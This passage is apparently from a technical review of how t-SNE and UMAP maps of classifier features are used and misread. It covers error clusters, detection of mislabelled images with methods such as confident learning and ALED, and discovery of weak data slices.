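If the objective is almost flat in some direction, the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero and the score is high. A tiny change in the features can then move the point a long way.

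To test the perturbation score, the team mapped CIFAR-10 test pictures together with texture photographs, which belong to none of the ten classes. Some textures landed in the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. The score separated them from the proper members of these clusters with an average AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Two standard outlier detectors, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, reached 0.70 and 0.41. The score also correlated positively (0.49 to 0.64) with the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly the network spreads them.

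The figure of 0.75 measures how well the score finds foreign images in three selected clusters, not how well it finds misclassified images, which may have stable positions. An analyst with access to the classifier can also calculate the entropy without a map. The perturbation score is most useful as a prompt to look up an image's neighbours in the original features.

The singularity score helps in choosing the perplexity. As perplexity rises, the average of the highest 5% of scores falls quickly and then levels off. Liu, Ma and Zhong recommend a perplexity near the point where it levels off, which was 25 for gene measurements from 421 mouse stem cells. They then correlated each cell's distances to its neighbours in the data with the corresponding distances on the map. The median correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.50 at a perplexity of 3, which an earlier method had chosen.

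Computing the singularity scores for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images took 16 seconds on a laptop. The exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per image, or about 49 hours for all 5,000. Approximations and a preliminary selection of points reduced the average to half a second per image. An analyst can also compute the exact score only for the errors of interest, which takes about 15 minutes for 25 misclassified images.

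### Stable maps of noise

Repeating a projection with several seeds protects against accidents of a single run. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) describes how much repeated runs can differ and why agreement between them is not enough to show that a map is faithful. The researchers ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. They shifted, rotated and rescaled the maps to match a reference map, then measured the remaining differences, which varied widely between datasets.

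For one artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, even with the same settings.

Another dataset was a bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, with no clusters. Its maps were extremely stable, and the median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run, but every map had dense and sparse areas that do not exist in the distribution the data came from. A new seed changes the random part of the layout but not the sample, so an error cluster that appears in every run may still be a chance clump in the data.

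To reduce false structure, the researchers change the data slightly before each run, by adding random noise or leaving out some of the points, and then take each point's median position across runs. With 1% or 5% noise, the usual quality measures changed little on average and the false structure became weaker, although the evidence for the weakening is mainly a visual example. With more noise or with subsampling, the combined maps preserved local neighbourhoods less well, but several measures of the overall arrangement improved.

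Error clusters are local and often small, so small changes to the data are best for checking them. A random sample of 90% of the images keeps about 22 or 23 members of a group of 25, which is enough for the group to reappear, while a 10% sample would keep only two or three.

### How people misread the maps

Researchers often present a map of hidden features as evidence that a network has learned to separate its classes. Draganov and Dohn list 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP on learned features, and they tested this use in a small informal experiment. They trained a network at a slow rate on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and mapped the features of its last convolutional layer at four moments during training. The network had over 90% accuracy at three of these moments and about 70% at the other. They showed the t-SNE and UMAP maps to colleagues and asked which moment had the low accuracy.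 About half chose correctly.

Guessing among four candidates would succeed 25% of the time, so a success rate of one half does not mean that the maps were useless. Draganov and Dohn do not give the number of colleagues, so we cannot tell how likely this result was by luck. The probability of at least half guessing correctly would be 11% with eight colleagues, but about 1% with twenty. Some of the network's low accuracy may also have come from layers after the one mapped, and no map of the earlier features could have shown that. The result is still a warning, because many colleagues missed a drop in accuracy of more than 20 percentage points.

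*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study. It reviews 136 papers from data visualisation journals and conferences that use projections for interactive analysis. t-SNE appears in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, often for tasks that these methods do not suit. In 44% of the papers, the researchers did not explain their choice of projection. Others chose one because it produced visually distinct clusters, although t-SNE can draw such clusters from weakly separated data.

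Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections and 8 who study them. They conclude that the misuse happens mainly because users know too little about the methods. Several users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", and the many papers warning about misuse had not changed how they worked. The team therefore proposes, somewhat reluctantly, that software should choose the projection and its settings for the task. That might prevent some mistakes, but it would also give users less reason to learn how the methods work.

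### What t-SNE and UMAP do well

The same review contains the best defence of these methods. Jeon and colleagues divide map reading into seven tasks and use earlier experiments and user studies to decide which projections suit each. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) tries to reproduce the distances between all pairs of points.

| Task | Example from error diagnosis | Better suited |
|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Which images resemble this misclassified cat? | t-SNE, UMAP |
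| Finding clusters | Do some of the errors form a group? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | Does this image lie outside the cluster for its label? | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | Which of two errors is more like a dog? | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how well classes separate | Does the network separate cats from dogs better than cats from foxes? | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | Is a group of errors closer to the dogs or the foxes? | PCA, MDS |
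| Comparing densities | Are the misclassified cats more varied than the others? | PCA, MDS |

Theory gives some reason to trust t-SNE and UMAP maps. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs that t-SNE keeps compact, well-separated clusters apart, and they note that being unaffected by an added constant may help it filter out noise. However, they also cite real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to separate under reasonable settings. For UMAP, Draganov and Dohn argue that two points close together on the map should have strongly overlapping neighbourhoods in the data. Their argument depends on a conjecture, supported by their experiments but not proven, that UMAP approximately solves a simpler problem.

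The rating for outliers and the finding that t-SNE hides them seem to conflict because the two groups of researchers mean partly different things by "outlier". Jeon and colleagues include points whose class membership is doubtful, such as an image labelled "cat" that lies among the dogs. t-SNE can reveal that image because it has close neighbours in another class. Bergam and colleagues study points that are far from all others. For those points, distances in the original features are more reliable.

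For the last four tasks in the table, the analyst often doesn't need a map. For example, to find out whether a group of errors is closer to the dogs or the foxes, the analyst can compare average distances in the original features. These are also more accurate than distances on a PCA map, which may contain only a small share of the variance.

### Checking the whole map

The first check compares each image's k nearest neighbours on the map, where k might be 10, with its k nearest neighbours in the full feature vectors, before any reduction with PCA. Let r(i, j) be the rank of image j when the other images are sorted by feature distance from image i, so the nearest has rank 1, and let q(i, j) be the corresponding rank on the map. The set F_i contains the false neighbours of i, which are among its k nearest on the map but not in the features. The set M_i contains its lost neighbours, which are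 among its k nearest in the features but not on the map.

Trustworthiness measures the damage from false neighbours:

T(k) = 1 − 2 / (N k (2N − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j in F_i} (r(i, j) − k).

Continuity does the same for lost neighbours:

C(k) = 1 − 2 / (N k (2N − 3k − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j in M_i} (q(i, j) − k).

Trustworthiness and continuity both equal 1 if every image has the same k neighbours on the map and in the features. The factor in front keeps them between 0 and 1 when k is less than half of N. Low trustworthiness is a reason to suspect that the projection created a group, and low continuity is a reason to suspect that it broke one up.

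Trustworthiness can be high even when many of an image's neighbours on the map are false. Suppose there are 1,000 images, and four of one image's ten neighbours on the map are false, with feature ranks of 15, 30, 110 and 500. The penalties are 5, 20, 100 and 490, which add up to 615. For that image alone, trustworthiness is 1 − 2 × 615 / (10 × 1,969), or 0.94. A random layout scores about 0.50.

A simpler measure is neighbour agreement, the share of an image's k nearest neighbours on the map that are also among its k nearest neighbours in the features. It is 60% in this example and would average 1% if the images were placed at random. The analyst should calculate it separately for the misclassified images, because there may be too few of them to change the overall average much. For example, if agreement is 60% for 940 correctly classified images and 20% for 60 misclassified ones, the overall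 average is still about 58%.

### Checking a group of errors

A good average does not guarantee that a particular group is real, so the analyst next checks the errors themselves. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images are labeled "cat" and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. For each misclassified cat, the analyst finds the ten nearest other cats in the original features and counts how many are also misclassified. If the errors were spread at random among the cats, the average count would be 10 × 29 / 99, or about 2.9. An average of 7 would suggest that the errors cluster in the original features and not only on the map.

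To see how unusual that is, the analyst can shuffle the error marks among the 100 cats 1,000 times and repeat the count each time. The count should include all misclassified cats, not just those inside the loop, because the analyst chose the loop for its errors. The marks should be shuffled only among cats because images of the same class are usually neighbours anyway. If the original count is far above the shuffled ones, the errors lie close together in the features, but the test doesn't show why. Cats near the dog boundary would give the same result without sharing any describable property.

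The silhouette score then measures how separate the group is from the correctly classified cats. If the score is near zero, the group overlaps with the rest of the class in the features, and the white space around it on the map doesn't reflect a real gap.

Runs are better compared by neighbours than by coordinates, because a map can rotate or rearrange its clusters while the same points stay next to each other. For each pair of errors in the group, the analyst records the share of runs in which one is among the other's ten nearest points on the map. This share should stay high across seeds, across moderate changes in perplexity or in UMAP's number of neighbours, and when 1% to 5% noise is added. If a group appears only at a perplexity of 10, it may be a small real group or a fragment, and the analyst should decide which by checking its neighbours in the features.

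A noise control tests whether the projection produces similar islands when the classes have no subgroups. For each class, the analyst generates one random vector per image from a bell-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real features. If the feature vectors are long, it is easier to reduce both datasets with PCA first. The analyst then projects the random vectors with the same settings used for the real features. Any islands that appear within a class must come from chance variation in the random sample or from the projection. If the islands on the real map are no clearer than these, they are not evidence of subgroups.

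The last comparison is with a PCA map of the class. PCA cannot create gaps by pushing points apart, and it can reveal changes that UMAP misses. Draganov and Dohn took a flat sheet of points in three dimensions and added either a line of points sticking out from it or strong noise at right angles to it. The PCA map changed, but the UMAP map stayed much the same. If an error cluster is also separate on the PCA map, the separation is large in the features. If the cluster is not separate there, it may still be real, because it could differ from its class in a direction that the first two components leave out.

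A straight boundary fitted between the errors and the rest of the class is informative about that direction only if it also separates errors from correct predictions among new images. With 2,048 features and only 100 cats, a straight boundary can almost always separate the errors from the other cats, just as it can separate 30 cats chosen at random from the other 70.

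## Finding mislabelled images

When a classifier disagrees with an image's label, the image's position on the map and its class probabilities cannot show which is wrong. A correctly labelled cat with dog-like features gives much the same numbers as a dog labelled "cat". These numbers can be used to rank images by how suspicious they are, but someone has to look at the picture to tell the two cases apart.

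### What a list of suspects is worth

In an invented dataset of 10,000 images, 300 labels are wrong. A detection method flags 400 images, and 240 of them really have wrong labels. The method's precision, the share of flagged images with wrong labels, is 240 / 400 = 60%. Its recall, the share of all wrong labels that it finds, is 240 / 300 = 80%. The F1 score combines the two and is low if either is low:

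F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.69.

A random selection of 400 images would contain about 12 wrong labels. At 30 seconds per image, checking the flagged images takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 83 hours for the whole dataset.

If a reviewer corrects the 240 wrong labels, 60 remain. Giving all 400 images the class that the method suggests, without a review, would turn 160 correct labels into wrong ones and leave at least 220 wrong labels in total. At a precision of 30%, doing this would leave at least 460 wrong labels, more than there were at the start.

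With real data, nobody knows how many wrong labels the method missed. The analyst can estimate the number by checking a random sample of the 9,600 unflagged images, but the estimate will be rough. A sample of 500 would contain about three wrong labels. The whole unflagged set could then plausibly contain anywhere from about 12 to 167, which would put the method's recall between 59% and 95%.

### Correcting labels with a visual tool

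Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2020), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, describe an interactive tool for cleaning a labelled dataset. They distinguish three types of error and give each a score:

- A class interpretation error occurs when an annotator misunderstands a class and, say, labels every goose "duck". The score belongs to a pair of label and prediction, and is the number of images with that pair.
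- An instance interpretation error is a slip on a single image. The score is (p_max + 1 − p_label) / 2, where p_max is the highest class probability and p_label the probability of the recorded label.
- A similarity error occurs when nearly the same image enters the dataset more than once. The score is the visual similarity of two images with the same predicted class.

The instance scores of the two invented cats equal their dog probabilities, 0.97 and 0.60, so the tool would rank the more confident error higher.

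The work proceeds in five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labels as they are, then run it on every image in the dataset.
2. Open an overview table in which each cell stands for one pair of label and prediction. The tool puts the cells with the most misclassified images first, draws small bars for their instance scores, and marks cells that contain near-duplicates.
3. Select a cell, such as label "cat" and prediction "frog". The tool projects the images in that cell with UMAP. A tight group suggests a misunderstanding of the whole class, while a lone outlier may be a single slip.
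4. Select points, look at the pictures and their class probabilities, and change or confirm the labels. Delete unwanted duplicates.
5. Let the tool redraw the map without the images already dealt with. When the round is finished, retrain the classifier and begin again.

All images in a cell have the same label and the same prediction, so differences between classes do not take up space on the map. The tool gives the analyst two-dimensional positions by projecting either the pixels or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influence the prediction. It does not project hidden-layer features, but the same steps would also work with feature vectors from the penultimate layer.

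With this tool, Bäuerle and colleagues found a frog labelled "cat" in CIFAR-10. It moved away from the cats only after they had removed other outliers and rerun UMAP several times, a delay they attribute partly to UMAP's randomness. A mislabelled image can therefore start out inside the main group. In MNIST, their classifier was right on 99.3% of the 70,000 digits, which left 490 to inspect. One was a clear three labelled "five". Some ones and sevens were almost impossible to tell apart, probably because Americans and Europeans write them differently.

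A network that has memorised wrong training labels will predict those labels, so the first step will miss the errors. The researchers suggest stronger regularisation (restrictions that make memorising harder) or stopping the training early if the tool finds too few suspect images. Using predictions from cross-validation would address the problem more directly.

Ten people, only two of whom had experience with neural networks, tested the tool on a corrupted copy of MNIST. The team had given 3,330 digits wrong labels, all but five of them in large batches, such as 1,400 nines labelled "six". The classifier disagreed with about 4,000 labels. In 15 minutes, the participants changed an average of 2,902 labels, only 27.5 of them incorrectly, and reduced the number of wrong labels to 477. Some of the changes counted as incorrect involved digits that seem to be mislabelled in the original MNIST.

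These results apply mainly to batches of errors. The participants made more than three changes per second, so they must have relabelled many images at once, and the five isolated errors hardly affect the average. The study also had no comparison group that worked without the map. Most participants said the overview helped them most, so the sorted table may have helped more than UMAP.

UMAP can also reveal faulty images in a whole collection. In retrospective analyses of the public X-ray collections ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MURA, it separated anomalous images from the good data and grouped them by type of error. These clusters probably depend on faults that change how the image looks. An ordinary chest X-ray with the wrong diagnosis looks like the others, so it would normally stay in the main cluster.

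### Voting among neighbours

A simple numerical method compares each label with the labels of similar images. For image i, find the k nearest images in the full feature vectors and calculate the share of them that have each label:

v_i(c) = (number of the k neighbours labelled c) / k.

The method flags an image as possibly mislabelled if the class with the largest share of the vote among its nearest neighbours differs from its recorded label. For example, it flags an image labelled "cat" if eight of its eleven nearest neighbours are labelled "dog". The vote does not use the two-dimensional map, so false neighbours created by the projection cannot affect it.

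The features have to separate the classes well. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* warns that the vote becomes unreliable when the true class is only slightly more common than a wrong class among similar images.

As that 2021 paper explains, a small sample of neighbours can then have the wrong majority by chance. Suppose an image is correctly labelled "cat", and 90% of similar images are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog". With 11 neighbours, the probability of a dog majority is about 0.03%. If poor features mix the classes so that only 60% are cats, the probability rises to 25%, and the method wrongly flags a quarter of such cats.

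Voting also misses errors that come in groups. Imagenette's seven cars labelled "cassette player" lie close together in feature space. With k = 5, all five neighbours of each car could be other cars from the group, so the vote would match the wrong label. A larger k would help here, but it would also let the majority outvote small groups with correct labels more easily.

Some methods use the vote to correct labels as well as to find suspect ones. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a method that trains a network on the noisy labels, uses its features to find each image's neighbours, corrects labels by the neighbours' vote, and trains the network again on the corrected labels. Better labels should lead to better features and so to better votes, but mistaken corrections also carry over into the next round. Relabeler, the method in *A Data-Centric Framework for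 Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), checks labels with a classifier as well as the neighbours. It trains the classifier only on images whose labels are probably right and uses both to check the rest. It then adds the images that pass to the training set and trains the classifier again.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use class probabilities instead of neighbours to find mislabelled images. Their method gives each class its own threshold rather than flagging every misclassified image, because classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others. A probability of 0.6 may be high for one class and low for another.

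The inputs are the recorded labels and, for each image x, the probabilities p_j(x) from a network that did not train on that image. The researchers obtain these by cross-validation with four parts. The threshold for class j is the average probability of j among the N_j images labelled j:

t_j = (1 / N_j) Σ_{x labelled j} p_j(x).

The method then counts the images in a matrix C. An image x labelled i adds one to the cell C[i][j] if p_j(x) is at least t_j. If several classes reach their thresholds, the image counts only for the one with the highest probability. Images counted on the diagonal, where i = j, probably have correct labels, and those counted in other cells may be mislabelled.

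Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for cat, 0.70 for dog and 0.40 for fox. Three images show how the method differs from looking only at the predicted class:

| Recorded label | Probability of cat, dog, fox | Predicted class | Class that reaches its threshold | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | Cat | None | No |
| Cat | 0.50, 0.05, 0.45 | Cat | Fox | Yes |

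The second image is misclassified, but its cat probability is low compared with that of other cats, so the method does not count it. The third is not misclassified, so it would have no error mark on a map. It is a suspect because 0.45 is high for a fox and 0.50 is low for a cat.

The count matrix also gives an estimate of the total number of errors. Say 1,000 images have the label "cat", and the method counts 800 of them as cats, 30 as dogs and 10 as foxes. The other 160 reach no threshold. If they contain the same proportions as the 840 counted images, the label "cat" covers about 36 dogs and 12 foxes:

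30 / 840 × 1,000 ≈ 36 and 10 / 840 × 1,000 ≈ 12.

By default, the suspects are the 40 images in the off-diagonal cells. Alternatives are to take the 48 images with the lowest cat probability, or to take the 36 whose dog probability exceeds their cat probability by the most and the 12 whose fox probability does. Northcutt and colleagues recommend reviewing suspects in order of the recorded label's probability minus the highest other probability, lowest first. They remove suspects before retraining instead of relabelling them repeatedly, because repeated relabelling may not converge.

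Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a blurred picture of a dog is as likely to be mislabelled "cat" as a sharp one. The researchers consider this reasonable for many datasets, since annotators are more likely to confuse a leopard with a jaguar than with a bathtub. They also prove that the method can find every label error exactly, even with imperfect probabilities, if errors in those probabilities never push an image across a threshold it should not cross and some other conditions hold. A classifier that confidently mistakes cats in kennels for dogs violates the threshold condition.

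Some suspected label errors arise because classes overlap, not because annotators were careless. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 ImageNet pictures of missiles have the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the label is true but less specific than it could be. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) therefore uses its method to select likely errors for people to review.

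The researchers released their method as open-source software called cleanlab. In a tutorial, Cleanlab applies it to the 60,000 training pictures of Fashion-MNIST, with probabilities from three-fold cross-validation and all features from a single network. The predictions of the small, briefly trained networks differ from about 7,400 of the labels, and the software flags 3,585 as possible errors, which nobody checks in the tutorial. The software also uses the features to find 3,772 outliers. Neither list uses positions on a two-dimensional map.

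### Adaptive Label Error Detection

Class probabilities discard much of what the network has computed, and the final layer may fit wrong labels even when the features still separate the true classes. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, therefore look for errors among the feature vectors. Their method, ALED, handles two classes at a time:

1. Train a network on the recorded labels and take each image's feature vector from just before the final layer.
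2. Calculate the mean vector of each class, μ_0 and μ_1. Project all the vectors onto the direction μ_1 − μ_0, which separates the classes, and onto a few random directions, which preserve some of the remaining information.
3. Fit a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) to each class. ALED uses the minimum covariance determinant, an estimate based on the most compact part of the data, so that mislabelled images do not distort the fit.
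4. Repeat the random projections and the fits, ten times by default, and average the resulting likelihoods.
5. Flag an image if the average likelihood under the other class is more than twice the likelihood under the recorded class.

With r numbers per image after the projection, the likelihood of a reduced vector x under class c is

f_c(x) = exp(−½ (x − m_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (x − m_c)) / √((2π)^r |S_c|),

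where m_c is the fitted centre and S_c the fitted covariance, which describes the spread in every direction. The test is

Λ(x) = f_other(x) / f_recorded(x) > 2.

In one dimension, suppose the cats are centred at 0 and the dogs at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An image labelled "cat" at 2.5 has Λ = exp((2.5² − 1.5²) / 2) = 7.4, so ALED flags it. At 2.1, Λ is only 1.5, so ALED does not flag the image.

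ALED reduces the full features to two components by default. It does not use a t-SNE or UMAP map, and it averages over ten sets of random directions, which makes the result less dependent on any one projection.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested ALED on four sets of medical images: chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans, photographs of the retina, and images of two types of blood cell. They randomly changed 5% of the labels and fine-tuned pretrained networks on the altered datasets. The table shows averages over three trials with a DenseNet-121. The F1 scores are calculated from the average precision and recall.

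| Dataset | Confident learning: precision | Recall | F1 | ALED: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 94% | 42% | 58% | 84% | 85% | 84% |
| BreastMNIST | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 7% | 12% |
| RetinaMNIST | 26% | 14% | 18% | 32% | 47% | 38% |
| BloodMNIST | 100% | 29% | 45% | 96% | 91% | 93% |

On the chest X-rays and the blood cells, ALED found two to three times as many of the wrong labels, with slightly lower precision. Results with a ResNet-50 were similar. Both methods did poorly on the breast scans, probably because there were only 546 training images. A variant of confident learning that uses neighbours in feature space found more wrong labels than the standard version on all four datasets, but fewer than ALED.

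When the networks started from random weights, ALED's precision on the chest X-rays fell to 57% with DenseNet-121 and 51% with ResNet-50. Its F1 scores were 70% and 64%, below the 79% that confident learning reached with both networks. The researchers suspect that networks trained from scratch on small datasets do not produce features close enough to a Gaussian distribution.

Much of ALED's advantage also comes from the threshold it uses to flag suspect images. Across all possible thresholds, the two methods often had similar trade-offs between precision and recall. A reviewer who only has time to check the 400 top-ranked images may therefore gain little by switching methods.

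The comparison may also have disadvantaged confident learning, which needs probabilities for images the network has not trained on. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a single network trained on the mislabelled images and do not mention cross-validation. If the probabilities came from that network, memorised labels could explain part of the low recall.

In a separate experiment, the team mislabelled 10% of the chest X-rays, removed the images each method flagged, and retrained the network. Errors on a clean test set fell by 34% with ALED, 6% with confident learning and 14% with confident learning's feature-based variant. All these tests used random label changes, which are easier to simulate than human mistakes.

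### Tests on real label errors

When errors are simulated by assigning labels at random, an image mislabelled "cat" may show a typical dog. Human annotators are more likely to mislabel images that are hard to recognise, and a classifier may struggle with those too. Methods that do well on simulated errors can therefore do much worse on real ones.

*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, covering 114 diagnoses. The original labels came from captions in online medical atlases. Medical crowd workers saw each photograph with its diagnosis and judged whether the label was clearly wrong. A statistical model combined their answers, giving more weight to workers who seemed more reliable, and three experienced dermatologists checked a sample. By this standard, 5,346 labels (32%) were wrong.

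None of the methods found these errors reliably. Confident learning ranked wrong labels above correct ones with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance. The best method, SelfClean, which uses features from self-supervised learning, reached 0.58. At most 35 of the 100 highest-ranked images had wrong labels, compared with about 32 expected in a random selection. SelfClean was much better at finding near-duplicates, with an AUC of 0.92 and no mistakes among its 1,000 highest-ranked pairs.

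The low scores may partly reflect uncertainty in the benchmark. The dermatologists often disagreed about which labels were wrong, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Their majority verdict matched the crowd's on only 67% of the sampled images, although the sample deliberately included many doubtful cases. Even a perfect detector would score below 1 if some of the verdicts were mistaken. Gröger and colleagues report that the ranking of the methods holds up despite this.

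Skin conditions are also unusually hard to tell apart, so the team ran the methods on CIFAR-10N, which contains new human labels for CIFAR-10's images of everyday objects. SelfClean again did best, but its AUC was only 0.61, so the weak results are not confined to dermatology.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a similar gap for object detection, where a model draws a box around each object in a picture. Label errors there include missing and misplaced boxes. All the methods seemed to perform poorly on real errors, in contrast to earlier work, which mostly used simulated ones. A naive baseline found nearly all the errors, but its precision was 0.4% to 2%, so a reviewer would have to check 50 to 250 suggestions for each real error.

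Results can be better when the labels have only a few possible values. In Liu and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, the flagged labels had a precision of 52% and a recall of 62%. Before relying on a method, an analyst can have experts check 100 or 200 flagged labels from their own dataset and calculate the precision.

### Rare images and expert review

All of these methods tend to flag rare images that are correctly labelled. If a dataset contains only three hairless cats, at most two of the 11 neighbours voting on a hairless cat can also be hairless, so the other nine determine the result. Confident learning compares each hairless cat with an average dominated by ordinary cats. ALED tests which of two classes fits an image better, but not whether either fits well. In the one-dimensional example, an unusual cat at 10 is far from both groups, but it is closer to the dogs and gets a ratio of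 e³², or about 80 trillion.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that missing a wrong label often does more harm than removing a correct image, especially in large datasets with many similar pictures. This is reasonable for typical images of a class, but not for the three hairless cats, because no similar pictures could replace them. Removing them would make the classifier less accurate on the kind of image it already classifies poorly.

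If an image suspected of being mislabelled also appears on a separate list of outliers, such as the one from Cleanlab, it may simply be unusual. But an unusual image can also have a wrong label, so appearing on the list does not mean the label is correct.

For everyday objects, a careful person can usually decide whether a label is wrong. Medical images need specialists, who should have access to the records where possible, because a diagnosis that looks implausible in a photograph may rest on a biopsy. The agreement figures for skin conditions are a reason to ask at least two experts to judge each suspect image independently and to allow "uncertain" as an answer. Asking experts for a new diagnosis forces a choice and will produce more disagreements than asking whether the label is clearly wrong, which leaves doubtful labels in place.

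In the invented dataset, the reviewers would find that 240 labels were wrong and the other 160 were correct. Many of the 160 correctly labelled images would be ones the classifier got wrong, and the analyst could search these for a common weakness in the classifier.

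## Grouping errors into systematic weaknesses

Once reviewers have removed the label errors, the remaining errors are the classifier's own, and some may share a cause. The analyst can look for groups by drawing loops around points on the map, or automate the search with a slice discovery method. Some of these methods group images by their positions on a two-dimensional map, so testing those methods also shows how useful such a map is for finding systematic errors.

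### What counts as a weak slice

Write acc(S) for the classifier's accuracy on a slice S and acc(not S) for its accuracy on all other images. By the definition of Eyuboglu and colleagues, the slice is weak if

acc(S) < acc(not S) − ε,

where ε is a margin that the analyst chooses. They used 10 percentage points. A slice discovery method receives the trained classifier and a set of labelled images, and returns groups of images. It succeeds if, for every weak slice, at least one of the groups consists mainly of images from that slice.

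Under this definition, a slice can count as weak even when one of the properties that define it has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of all images but on only 70% of cats, whether or not they are in kennels. "Cats in kennels" then counts as a weak slice. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) avoids this by comparing images of the same class with and without the property.

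A systematic weakness is a group of images that has a high error rate and shares a property that a person can recognise. The error rate alone is not enough, because a random handful of misclassified images has an error rate of 100% and nothing in common. No formula fully captures whether a person can recognise a shared property. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a method can also mislead by returning only the misclassified images from a group. If a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, returning only the other 10% gives the impression that it fails on all of them.

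### How the methods work

Most methods follow the same steps. They take a feature vector for each image, sometimes reduce its dimensions, form groups that are similar in both features and errors, and rank the groups. Five methods appear repeatedly in comparisons:

| Method | Features | Reduction | How it forms groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Classifier's own | UMAP | Clusters each class separately |
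| Spotlight | Classifier's own | None | Searches for one region of high loss at a time |
| Barlow | A network trained to resist adversarial changes | None | Splits the images with a decision tree |
| Domino | CLIP | PCA to 128 dimensions | Clusters features, labels and predictions together |
| PlaneSpot | Classifier's own | scvis to 2 dimensions | Clusters map positions and confidence together |

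GEORGE, Domino and PlaneSpot use Gaussian mixture models, which treat the data as overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimate each cloud's centre, spread and share of the images. Each image then has a probability of belonging to each cloud.

GEORGE clusters the images of one class after reducing their features with UMAP. A simple way to make the clusters reflect errors is to add each image's loss to its feature vector. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often failed, probably because one number among hundreds has little influence.

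Spotlight looks for a round region of the feature space where the average loss is high. With ℓ_i for the loss on image i, it moves and resizes the region to maximise

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i / Σ_i w_i,

where the weight w_i falls as the distance from the region's centre grows. Without a further rule, the region could shrink onto the single worst error, so the weights must add up to a minimum, such as 2% of the images. The loss doesn't distinguish cats classified as dogs from dogs classified as cats, so one region may mix the two.

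Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, makes labels and predictions part of the mixture model. It maximises

L = Σ_i log Σ_j π_j N_j(z_i) [P_j(y_i) Q_j(ŷ_i)]^γ.

Here π_j is cluster j's share of the images, and N_j(z_i) is the cluster's Gaussian density at z_i, the feature vector of image i. P_j(y_i) is the share of images in the cluster with the same recorded label as image i, and Q_j(ŷ_i) is the share with the same prediction. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with the features.

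Suppose two equally large clusters contain only images labelled "cat". The classifier predicts "dog" for 90% of cluster A and 5% of cluster B. A new image has the label "cat" and the prediction "dog", which favours A by 18 to 1. But its features lie exactly at the centre of B and half a standard deviation from the centre of A in each of the 128 dimensions. Together, these small differences favour B by e¹⁶, or about 9 million to 1. With γ = 1, the image goes to B, among the correctly classified cats. With γ = 10, the value that Eyuboglu and colleagues used, the error favours A by 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion to 1, so the image goes to A. They advise lowering γ if the groups seem to have nothing in common and raising it if the classifier does well on them.

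Domino starts each cluster with images that come almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix. It fits 25 clusters and ranks them by the difference between labels and predictions,

Σ_c |P_j(c) − Q_j(c)|.

In the example, this is 1.8 for A and 0.1 for B. The ranking can miss errors that cancel out. A cluster of 50 cats classified as dogs and 50 dogs classified as cats would score zero, although every prediction in it is wrong. Starting from single cells makes such mixtures less likely.

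PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced, is closest to what an analyst does with a map. It handles one class at a time:

1. Take the feature vectors of all images in the class from the penultimate layer.
2. Reduce them to two coordinates with scvis, the projection that combines t-SNE's objective with an autoencoder, and rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1.
3. Add a third number, w × h_i, where h_i is the probability that the classifier gives the recorded class and w is a small weight.
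4. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the three numbers. The Bayesian information criterion sets the number of clusters by weighing a better fit against the cost of extra parameters.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

If a cluster of n images contains e errors, its score is e²/n. A cluster with 25 errors among 30 images scores 20.8. A cluster of five images, all errors, scores only 5, and one with 40 errors among 400 images scores 4. Clusters therefore rank higher when they are reasonably large and have a high error rate.

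*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. For each false detection or missed object, it combines the features of the box with those of a surrounding region twice its size, since the setting may explain the error. It then reduces the features to ten dimensions with UMAP and groups the errors with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves out isolated points. For a car detector, one group contained errors at an airport and another contained errors involving motorcycles.

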